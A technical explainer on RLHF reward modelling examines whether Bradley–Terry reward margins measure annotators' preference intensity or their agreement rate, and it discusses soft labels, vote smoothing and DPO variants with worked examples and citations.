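# Whether reward-model margins should express preference intensity or annotator agreement

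## What a reward margin is and the two things it could measure

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response, usually a language model's answer to a prompt. Developers train it on judgements, by people or by another AI system, of which of two responses is better. They then use its scores to train a language model to give the kind of response that people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. It is now one stage of training among several, including imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can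 check. Developers use it mostly for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone.

The reward margin is the difference between the scores a reward model gives to two responses to the same prompt. Its sign shows which response the model ranks higher. The meaning of its size is less clear, because the usual training data record only which response was chosen.

### From choices to scores

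An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Many interfaces also let the annotator grade how strong the preference is, for instance on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and a strong preference for one response at each end. According to Lambert, developers most commonly discard the grade and keep only the winner and the loser.

The reward model is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. To connect such numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams from match results. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the assumption is that

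P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward margin. A margin of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50 per cent, a margin of 1 to 73 per cent, 2 to 88 per cent and 4 to 98 per cent. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

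Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's responses, and an algorithm uses those scores as rewards to adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

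### What varies when choices vary

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability, so it needs a source of randomness. That source is clear in sport, where the weaker team sometimes wins, but not in preferences. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the usual interpretation gives every response a fixed true value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias before choosing deterministically. The only randomness is in which annotator makes the comparison. They point out that the same formula also follows if annotators have no biases and the comparison itself is random.

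The probability in the formula can therefore describe two things. When annotators differ from one another, it is an agreement rate, the share of them who prefer a given response of a pair. It can also describe choice noise, the tendency of one person to answer the same comparison differently on different occasions. In that case, a wide margin suggests a strong preference intensity, which is how much better that person finds one response than the other. Someone who picks A every time probably finds A much better, while someone who picks it slightly more often than not probably finds the two about equal.

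The data seldom show which situation produced them. Developers normally pool choices from many annotators into one dataset without regard to who made them. Sun and colleagues add that annotators typically compare a given pair only once. A single comparison isn't enough to tell whether another annotator would have disagreed, or whether the same annotator would have chosen differently a week later.

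Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard practice of treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of one common truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects that reading, arguing that pooled comparisons recover only a score that summarises one particular way of aggregating people, not a neutral human preference. A Bradley–Terry margin fitted to pooled labels tends towards a value set by the agreement rate, however strong the individual preferences are, so it is closer to a measure of agreement than of intensity.

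Choice noise can be substantial. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM, a dataset of human ratings of AI responses, for cases where one annotator had rated nearly the same thing twice. In about a fifth of the 683 pairs they found, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of the 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no opinion to report. They attributed another 14 to judgements formed on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because neutrality seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

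These figures come from ratings rather than pairwise choices, so they do not carry over directly, but they do complicate the link between noise and intensity. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a real but weak preference worth training on. The annotator who rated the greeting has no preference to measure, and pooled labels mix that annotator's answers with everyone else's.

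### A typo and a refusal

Suppose ten annotators compare two answers to a cooking question that are identical except for a typo in one, and all ten slightly prefer the clean one. The same annotators then compare two responses to a sensitive request, one that answers it and one that declines. Seven prefer the answer and three prefer the refusal, all strongly. The first pair should get the larger reward margin if margins express annotator agreement, but the second should if they express preference intensity.

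The typo pair has the larger margin if margins measure agreement, because all ten annotators prefer the same response, compared with seven out of ten for the sensitive request. The sensitive request has the larger margin if they measure intensity, since nobody cares much about a typo. In an invented scoring scheme that illustrates the conflict, a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 5, with a minus sign for anyone who prefers the refusal.

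| | Typo | Sensitive request |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate for the leading response | 100% | 70% |
| Strength of each person's preference | 1 | 5 |
| Difference in average utility | +1 | +2 |

Average utility is the mean, over people, of how good each finds a response. In the sensitive case, seven people contribute +5 and three contribute −5, so the mean difference is +2. Intensity can refer either to how strongly individuals feel or to the net of their feelings. A margin is one signed number, so it can only represent the net. The net can also change sign without any votes changing. If the three who want a refusal prefer it by 12 instead of 5, the mean difference becomes −0.1 and the refusal has the higher average utility. These calculations assume a common scale, on which one person's 5 equals another's, and the ten choices alone do not provide one.

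Cases like the sensitive request occur in real preference data. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, that have several annotators per pair. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair and marked their preferred response as significantly or only slightly better. The disagreements included a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejected the premise and the other offered suggestions, and a request for help with a video game about overthrowing the US government, which one response refused and the other accepted enthusiastically. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other.

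Much of this information never reaches the reward model, because developers with several votes per pair commonly take the majority and train on a hard label, which shows only which response won. The typo pair and the sensitive pair then enter training as the same kind of record.

Researchers who want the margin to represent more than that disagree about what it should represent. Zhang and colleagues would have a reward model score the preferred response much higher where annotators agree, and give a tie or a modest lead where they diverge. They worry that a large margin on a divisive question teaches the language model to serve a single perspective. Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, take the difference between two scores to represent strength of preference. They imagine an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good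 and occasionally catastrophic. The system needs to know how strongly people prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one, because the risk may be worth taking only if the preference is strong. An agreement rate doesn't provide that information, since everyone might prefer the good outcome only slightly. The two positions conflict on the typo pair, where Zhang and colleagues' rule calls for a large margin and Kaufmann and colleagues' for a small one.

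The two quantities are easy to confuse, partly because they are often correlated. Kaufmann and colleagues use agreement between annotators as one of their proxies for strength. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests the connection on HelpSteer3, a dataset where annotators report strength on a signed scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. It withholds one annotator's judgement and checks whether stronger judgements from the others predict that the withheld one will favour the same response. The result supports treating strength labels as relevant to agreement, but it does not show that the steps of the scale are equally wide or that a given strength corresponds to a definite probability of agreement. This is roughly what one would expect if large differences in quality are usually obvious to everyone, with typos and refusals as the exceptions.

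### When only the order matters

The size of a reward margin seems not to matter for some uses. Best-of-N sampling, for example, keeps the highest-scoring response however small its lead. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that a reward model for such uses only needs to put responses in the right order, and that any transformation that preserves the order will do. Accuracy, the standard measure of reward models, does not depend on margin size either. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy is the share of pairs a reward model ranks correctly, so two models with entirely different margins can have the same accuracy.

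The size of the margins matters in reinforcement learning because training raises the average score of the responses that the language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives those responses nearly equal scores.

The ranking of responses can also be wrong. One prompt can combine the two contrasts if a language model can either answer the sensitive request or refuse it, with or without a typo. The ten annotators have the same preferences as before. None minds a typo very much, and seven would choose an answer with a typo over a clean refusal. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival, in an idealised setting where each response can receive any score and the agreement rate for every pair is known. If all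 four responses are equally common, the clean refusal wins 53 per cent of its comparisons, because it always beats the refusal with a typo and beats each answer three times in ten. It therefore ranks above the answer with a typo, which wins 47 per cent. Average utility gives the opposite order, since answering adds 2 and a typo subtracts 1. Best-of-N sampling with only these two candidates would return the clean refusal, even though seven of the ten annotators prefer the answer with a typo.

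### Two families of answers

A reward margin could express either how many people prefer a response or how much they prefer it. Some methods explicitly target agreement. Developers can train on a soft label, a probability such as the share of annotators who chose a response, instead of a single winner. They can also build a distributional reward model, which predicts a range of possible scores for a response, so a divided vote shows up as a wide range. These methods work best with several annotators per pair, which costs more than the single label that most large datasets have.

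The other family of methods estimates strength of preference from evidence beyond the choice itself. Researchers ask annotators how strongly they prefer the response they picked, or infer this strength from signals such as how long they took to decide. Here one label per pair can be enough, but somebody has to decide whether one annotator's "significantly better" means the same as another's.

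## Why training on pooled labels turns the margin into an agreement rate

Training on pooled labels moves each reward margin towards the logit of the agreement rate, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the agreement rate. This follows from the training loss alone, whatever the annotators' reasons for their choices. The result is exact for a single pair of responses, but approximate when a reward model has to score many responses that annotators have compared with one another.

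### A single pair

Suppose many annotators compare responses A and B, and a share p of them choose A. The reward model gives the pair a margin Δ in favour of A, so it predicts a choice of A with probability σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function. Each vote for A costs −log σ(Δ) and each vote for B costs −log(1 − σ(Δ)). The average penalty is

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

A small increase in Δ lowers the cost of a vote for A at the rate 1 − σ(Δ) and raises the cost of a vote for B at the rate σ(Δ). Weighting the two by their shares gives the slope of the penalty:

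dL/dΔ = −p(1 − σ(Δ)) + (1 − p)σ(Δ) = σ(Δ) − p.

If the model's predicted probability is below the agreement rate, the slope is negative and training increases the margin. If the prediction is too high, training reduces it. The penalty is lowest where σ(Δ) = p, which means

Δ = log(p / (1 − p)).

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) proves the same result for votes pooled from annotators with any mixture of preferences.

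| Agreement rate | Best-fitting margin |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 100% | unbounded |

The last row has no finite answer because the slope, σ(Δ) − 1, is negative at every margin, so a larger margin always reduces the penalty. In practice the margin stops growing when training ends or when an extra penalty on large scores limits it, so its size for a unanimous pair depends largely on the training settings.

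Nothing in this derivation depends on how much the annotators care. The sensitive request, with its vote of seven to three, gets a margin of 0.85, and the typo pair gets the largest margin that training allows. If all ten annotators cared a hundred times more about typos, they would still cast the same votes, and the margin would not change.

### What goes into the agreement rate

Intensity can still affect the votes indirectly, because people with weak preferences may waver. Let dᵢ be person i's preference intensity for A over B, negative if that person prefers B, and let βᵢ be the person's consistency, which is high for someone with little choice noise. If each person follows a Bradley–Terry model, person i chooses A with probability σ(βᵢdᵢ). Dong and colleagues use this formula with the same consistency for everyone. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical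 Guarantees* (2026) describes variants that estimate a separate consistency for each annotator. The agreement rate in a large pool of votes is then the average over people,

p = mean of σ(βᵢdᵢ),

and the margin is the logit of that average. One number now combines how strongly people feel, how consistently they choose and how many of them are on each side.

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that even a single person's labels contain information only about the product of intensity and consistency, so the labels can't separate the two. If someone cared twice as much but chose half as consistently, their pattern of votes would be the same.

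Consistency can vary a great deal between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. Participants' consistency ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a difference of one step, the least consistent participant would choose the right bar 61 per cent of the time and the most consistent 94 per cent. Judging angles differs from having a preference, so the range may be different for annotators of AI responses, but there is little reason to expect them all to be equally consistent.

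Xing's main concern is that consistency also varies between comparisons. A fluent answer with a subtle error may be much worse than the other answer. If few annotators notice the error, the votes split almost evenly and the margin is close to zero, as it would be for two equally good answers.

Three invented populations show how different situations can produce the same margin. In the hesitant population, everyone prefers A with an intensity of 0.85 and a consistency of 1, so each person chooses A 70 per cent of the time. In the divided population, 70 per cent prefer A and 30 per cent prefer B, all with an intensity of 5, and each person always chooses the option they prefer. In the unanimous population, everyone prefers A by only 0.01 but always chooses it.

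| Population | Average intensity for A | Agreement rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.85 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Divided | 2 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Unanimous | 0.01 | 100% | unbounded |

The margin equals the intensity only in the hesitant population. The divided population gets the same margin although its average intensity is more than twice as high, and the unanimous population gets the largest margin although its members have only a very weak preference.

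Asking people the same question twice would distinguish the hesitant population from the divided one. Hesitant annotators would repeat their choice 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while divided annotators would always repeat it. Ghafouri and colleagues propose using such repeat rates to test whether an annotator has a real preference. Rates near 50 per cent suggest that there is none. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small version of this test. Ten participants compared pairs of AI responses and repeated 75 of the judgements three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times 68 per cent of the time.

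If every comparison were equally noisy and nobody declared a tie, that figure would mean that people choose their favoured response about 80 per cent of the time. That much noise would hold the margin to about 1.4 even if all annotators had identical preferences. Slight preferences were also less stable than strong ones, so the researchers dropped the slight ones from their tests of reward models. The sample was only ten people, but the pattern supports the idea that people waver more when their preferences are weak.

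Comparisons among more than two responses can sometimes reveal hidden groups without any repeated questions. In *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) study a population of two groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores. They prove that, given unlimited data, the agreement rates for all pairs among five or more items almost always uniquely determine both sets of scores and the sizes of the groups. Reward-model data seldom come close to those conditions, since annotators typically compare each response with only one other. Even if the scores could be recovered, they would still be products of intensity and consistency.

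### Wavering people or differing people

The hesitant and divided populations get the same margin because the Bradley–Terry formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. One reading, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s, places it within each person. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that someone perceives the quality of each item with an error that varies from one occasion to the next, and picks whichever item seems better at the time. Thurstone assumed that the errors follow a normal distribution. If they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the difference between two errors has a logistic distribution, which gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The two versions usually fit data almost equally well.

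In the other reading, the randomness comes from differences between people, who each have the fixed personal biases that Sun and colleagues describe. This leads to the same formula if those biases vary across annotators the way Gumbel errors vary across occasions.

These readings give the margin different meanings. If people waver, the margin is the intensity divided by the typical size of their errors. If people differ, and their intensities follow a logistic distribution with mean m and scale s, the share who prefer A is σ(m/s). The margin is then m/s, the average intensity divided by the spread of opinion. A margin of 2 could come from an average of 2 with a spread of 1, or from an average of 0.02 with a spread of 0.01. The typo pair gets a large margin because its average intensity, though small, is large relative to its spread.

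The margin measures intensity if the divisor is the same for every pair. Xing identifies one such case, in which everyone shares the same intensities and consistency is the same for all people and comparisons. Every margin is then the intensity multiplied by one constant. If people differ from each other but each person always answers the same way, the equivalent condition is that opinions are equally spread out on every pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the learned scores rank responses by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under mild conditions on that distribution. They also prove that comparisons alone cannot guarantee this ranking in general.

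Equal spread is a strong assumption for the questions people ask AI systems. Opinions about refusals are likely to vary far more than opinions about typos, and the margin is the average intensity divided by a number that is larger where people disagree more. The assumption is safer within a narrow domain, such as comparing news summaries for clarity, where annotators apply similar standards and the comparisons are about equally difficult.

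Differences in consistency alone can distort the scale. Suppose all annotators have the same preference intensities, but half have a consistency of 0.45 and half 2.70, the two extremes in the experiment with tilted bars. Intensities of 1, 2 and 3 then produce margins of 1.23, 1.76 and 2.16. The margin still grows with intensity, but tripling the intensity less than doubles the margin.

### When no set of scores fits

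If a reward model scores A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C, it must score A 2 points above C. The logits of agreement rates don't have to add up this way. In the population with two levels of consistency, suppose that everyone prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 1 and A to C by 2. Matching the agreement rates would require margins of 1.23, 1.23 and 1.76. No three scores have those differences, because the first two margins add up to 2.46.

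According to Xing, a perfect fit is possible exactly when the logits of the agreement rates sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses, with a minus sign for each step that goes against the majority. Here, the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 1.23 + 1.23 − 1.76 = 0.70. Hamilton and colleagues trace the condition to work by I. J. Good in 1955 and give an equivalent version in terms of probabilities, in which the sequence "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" must be exactly as likely as the same sequence with every result reversed.

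Disagreement between people can break the condition more severely. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two-thirds of choices favour A over B, two-thirds favour B over C and two-thirds favour C over A. Three equally large groups with consistent rankings would produce this result if one ranked the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A and the last C, A, B. Each pair on its own would get a margin of 0.69, but these margins add up to 2.08 around the cycle. If each pair is equally common in the data, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, so every margin is zero, as if the annotators had split evenly on every pair.

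Cycles can do this because there are many more agreement rates than scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities but only n − 1 free score differences. For ten responses, nine score differences have to account for 45 agreement rates.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, approach the same question through the way a dataset comes about. They prove that one score per response always fits if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently of each other. The score is then

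r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)),

where p₊(y) is the probability of drawing y as the preferred response and p₋(y) the probability of drawing it as the rejected one. The score therefore depends on how often a response wins relative to how often it loses. The reverse also holds in a looser sense: any set of agreement rates that one score can fit could have come from a process of this kind.

Developers can satisfy this condition by building a dataset from separate generators of good and bad responses. They are likely to violate it if they create a preferred response by editing a rejected one, as in the typo pair, because the two responses are then closely related. Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong dependence between the two responses as a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may not suit the data.

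Training still produces scores when no scores fit the agreement rates perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the training penalty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the actual agreement rates and those the model predicts. Training therefore looks for the closest set of agreement rates that a single score per response can express. Pairs that appear more often in the data have more weight in the average, so changing how often annotators see each pair can change the scores, even if nobody's preferences change.

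They tested this on synthetic data with 16 items. One dataset followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other was designed to depart from it without changing the projection. In both cases, the learned scores approached the same target as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted agreement rates fell to 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley–Terry data. It was still 6.6 points on the other dataset, because more data cannot remove an error that comes from the form of the model.

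It is less clear how badly real preferences violate the cycle condition. Xing tested it on 15,001 votes covering 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The part of the log-odds that no score could represent made up 4.2 per cent of their total squared size, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations where a single score per model was correct. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but its practical effect was tiny, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and the evidence weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Each score also describes a whole language model, averaged over many prompts. Cycles could be more common among responses to one divisive prompt, where the same few groups of annotators disagree each time.

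### Scores follow the average win rate

Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate, as in the example where the clean refusal ranked above the answer with a typo. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this holds whether or not a perfect fit exists. They call the average win rate the Borda count, after a voting method that gives candidates points for each rival a voter ranks below them.

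The proof extends the calculation for a single pair. The slope of the training loss with respect to one response's score is the sum of σ(Δ) − p over all its rivals. At the best fit this sum is zero, so the model's predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. The predicted number rises with the response's score, so a response with more wins must have a higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to ensure that a best fit exists. The argument still works because the slope of this penalty also rises with the score.

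The theorem requires unlimited data, unrestricted scores and pairs drawn uniformly at random. With pairs drawn this way, it doesn't matter which rivals a response beats. Hamilton and colleagues note that once the schedule of comparisons is fixed, win totals contain all the information the Bradley–Terry model uses to estimate scores.

This can reverse the order of two responses even when most choices favour the better response in every pair. In an example from Xing, the true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. About 60 per cent of choices favour A over B, 60 per cent favour A over C and 88 per cent favour B over C, perhaps because B's advantage over C is easier to notice. A's average win rate is therefore 60 per cent, while B's is 64 per cent. The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first although most people prefer A to B. If C were removed from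 the data, A would lead B by 0.41.

The win rate can also shrink the margin of a unanimous pair. Suppose annotators compare ten responses to one prompt, two of which are identical except that one has a typo. Everyone prefers the clean copy, and every other comparison splits evenly. The clean copy wins 56 per cent of its comparisons and the other copy 44 per cent. If every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting margin between the two copies is only 0.40, about what an isolated pair would get with 60 per cent agreement. A larger margin would fit the unanimous votes better but worsen the predictions for comparisons with the other eight responses.

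The margin for a trivial difference is now small, but Siththaranjan and colleagues' analysis suggests that this reflects rank rather than intensity. They show that when hidden differences between annotators account for all the randomness, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across people's rankings of the pool. The typo lowers the answer by only one place in each ranking. Two responses are far apart if people place many others between them, which may often happen when people strongly prefer one to the other. But the number of places depends on which responses are in the pool. Adding twenty versions of the answer, each with a slightly worse flaw than the last but none as bad as the typo, would widen the gap without making anyone care more about typos.

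Full tournaments like these are rare in reward-model data, so an isolated pair is usually the better guide. The logit of the agreement rate is therefore the natural target for each margin, but it is also difficult to reach when pairs are isolated.

### Limited models and single votes

Dong and colleagues show that if a reward model treats some responses as identical, its target for a pair is the average agreement rate over that pair and all the pairs it cannot distinguish from it. Suppose annotators agree 90 per cent of the time on one kind of pair and 50 per cent on another, and both kinds are equally common. A model that cannot distinguish the two kinds gives both a margin of 0.85, which corresponds to the average agreement rate of 70 per cent.

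A more detailed internal representation removes this averaging, but it also exposes cycles that a coarser model would hide. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess penalty into one part for lost distinctions and another for agreement rates that no score can fit. They measured both on synthetic preferences and on human judgements of jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers. As the representations became more detailed, the loss from missing distinctions fell and that from cycles rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

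The number of votes per pair is probably the tighter limit. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains AI judges to predict how annotators' votes will split, notes that the share of votes among m annotators is an unbiased estimate of the population's agreement rate, with variance proportional to 1/m. If the true rate is 70 per cent, a sample of ten annotators has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Rates within one standard error of the true rate correspond to margins from about 0.2 to 1.7. With 100 annotators, the range narrows to about 0.6 to 1.1.

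When only one annotator labels a pair, the share of votes for either response is always 0 or 100 per cent. A model flexible enough to memorise every pair would keep increasing the margin in favour of whichever response that person chose. It can learn an agreement rate of 70 per cent only by treating many similar pairs alike, so that dissenting votes on some of them limit the margins on the rest. Having so few votes per pair is one plausible reason why trained reward models often fail to track agreement.

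Collecting several votes per pair does not help if developers then reduce them to a single hard label for training, because the best-fitting margin for a seven-to-three split becomes unbounded instead of 0.85.

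## Soft labels and ensembles trained to match vote shares

Developers who have several votes for a pair can keep its margin finite by training on the vote share. If a share q of the annotators chose response A over response B, the soft-label loss is the average penalty that led to the logit, with q in place of the population's agreement rate p:

L(Δ) = −q log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) log(1 − σ(Δ)).

A vote of seven to three therefore still gives a best-fitting margin of 0.85.

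### One soft label or ten single votes

A soft label holds the same information as the individual votes, except for how many there were. Its loss is the average loss per vote, so recording m votes separately multiplies the total loss by m but leaves the best-fitting margin unchanged.

The factor m matters when pairs have different numbers of votes and the reward model cannot fit them all exactly. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two pairs. In one, nine of ten annotators chose the leading response, and in the other, one of two did. If each vote is a separate record, the combined share is ten votes out of twelve, which gives a margin of 1.61. If each pair counts once, the average share is 70 per cent and the margin is 0.85. Counting every vote uses more of the evidence but gives more influence to pairs that the developers sent to more annotators.

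In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) prove a related result for training that draws one vote at random for each example on every pass through the data. The expected loss equals the soft-label loss, and the random draws only add noise. They tested this on 10,000 photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. Random draws and soft labels predicted the human votes about equally well, with average log penalties of 0.505 and 0.510, while majority labels gave 0.728. Accuracy at naming the most popular category was 87 per cent for random draws and soft labels and 86 per cent for majority labels. Majority labels therefore do little harm when a model only has to pick the most popular category, but much more when it has to estimate how the votes are split.

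A majority label sets no finite target for the margin, so training pushes it up in the same way whether the vote was six to four or ten to zero. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from Reddit, where four comments on a post about sugar in recipes received 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. With hard labels, the pair with 101 and 9 votes gets the same label as the pair with 15 and 14.

Cho and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. A response's score in DPO is a constant β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began. If the margin keeps growing, the language model keeps moving away from its starting point, which is one reason developers often stop DPO early. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor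 Guidance* that soft labels produced smaller margins than majority labels.

### What four votes can show

The vote share is an estimate of the agreement rate, and usually a poor one, because few people label each pair. MultiPref has four annotators per pair and HelpSteer2 has about three and a half on average. Suppose that 70 per cent of the population prefers response A to response B, and four people vote. All four choose A with probability 0.7⁴, or 24.0 per cent, and all four choose B with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.8 per cent. The vote is therefore unanimous about a quarter of the time, even though the population is divided.

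| Votes for A and B | Probability | Margin from the raw share | Margin after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 24.0% | unbounded | 1.61 |
| 3–1 | 41.2% | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 2–2 | 26.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1–3 | 7.6% | −1.10 | −0.69 |
| 0–4 | 0.8% | unbounded, in favour of B | −1.61 |

None of these outcomes gives the correct margin of 0.85. The standard error of the share is 23 percentage points. Unanimous votes are also weaker evidence of consensus than they look. If half the pairs in a dataset had a true split of 70 to 30 and everyone agreed on the rest, a fifth of the unanimous votes would come from the 70-to-30 pairs.

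These errors do not bias the soft-label loss. It is linear in q, so its average over many samples of four annotators equals the loss at the true agreement rate. The errors still do harm if a model memorises individual pairs, as Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's experiment with photographs illustrates. Keeping each randomly drawn label for 50 passes, instead of drawing a new one each time, raised the log penalty from 0.503 to 0.669. With only five votes per photograph, training on the votes in rotation did slightly better than training on their average (0.565 against 0.586). That comparison rests on five runs, and nobody has shown that it carries over to reward models.

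The last column of the table shows one remedy. Cho and colleagues replace the raw share with

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

where v₁ and v₂ are the vote counts. This amounts to adding c imaginary votes to each side. With c = 1, a 4–0 vote becomes a soft label of 83 per cent, and the Reddit pairs become 91 per cent for 101 to 9 and 52 per cent for 15 to 14. The adjustment shrinks as real votes accumulate.

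Smoothing reduces the error for some pairs and increases it for others. For the pair with a 70 per cent agreement rate, it reduces the typical error from 23 points to 17. For the typo pair, on which everyone agrees, the raw share is exactly right and the smoothed one is 17 points too low. The formula gives the smallest expected squared error only if c reflects how agreement rates vary across the dataset. Setting c = 1 amounts to assuming that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally common.

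Cho and colleagues used the smoothed shares to train a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of the model before preference training 52 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary DPO. But a version of DPO that ignored the vote counts and treated every label as 70 per cent certain reached 48 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so most of the gain could come from restraining the margins rather than from using the vote counts. With the smaller Pythia 2.8B, their method and ordinary DPO were almost level, at 53.4 and 52.9 per cent.

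### Borrowing votes from similar pairs

Another remedy is to combine votes on different pairs. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, describe a typical training set as a large number of very small opinion samples, and propose pooling the labels of similar items. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a version for Bradley–Terry scores that computes each response's score as a weighted sum over similar prompts and responses, measuring similarity from a language model's numerical representations of the text. Each new vote therefore also changes the predictions for similar pairs.

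An ordinary reward model can approximate vote shares without soft labels or ensembles, because it tends to score similar texts similarly. *Judging with Confidence* compares two ways to spend 50,000 votes, either one vote on each of 50,000 pairs or ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs. AI judges trained on the single votes predicted vote shares more accurately, with mean squared errors of 0.076 using Gemma and 0.089 using Qwen. The best judges trained on ten votes per pair had errors of 0.097 and 0.103.

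The judges also differed in training method. Those with ten votes per pair learned to reproduce the vote share directly, while those with one vote per pair learned by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 − (p̂ − y)² for predicting p̂ when the vote was y (1 or 0). The average reward is highest when p̂ equals the agreement rate, so the judge can learn the rate without seeing a vote share. With a logarithmic reward, the single-vote Qwen judge had an error of 0.119, worse than with ten votes per pair. The experiment gives some reason to prefer more pairs over more votes per pair, but it can't separate the effect of that choice from the effect of the training method. The voters were also copies of Google's Gemini model playing random personas.

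Borrowing also brings back the averaging that Dong and colleagues describe, so it helps only between pairs with similar levels of disagreement.

### Agreement as a weight on the training signal

Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the soft label to scale the training signal instead of setting a target for the margin. In the DPO loss, they replace the probability of the preferred response A with a weighted geometric average, π(A)^p · π(B)^(1−p), where π is the language model's probability of writing a response. For the rejected response they swap the weights. Since the margin is a difference of logarithms, this simply multiplies it by 2p − 1. The loss becomes

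−log σ((2p − 1)Δ).

A unanimous pair has a factor of 1 and gets the ordinary DPO loss. A pair with a 70 per cent soft label has a factor of 0.4, and an evenly split pair has no effect on training. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin upwards for the 70 per cent pair.

| Current margin | Hard label | Soft-label loss | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
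| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.09 |

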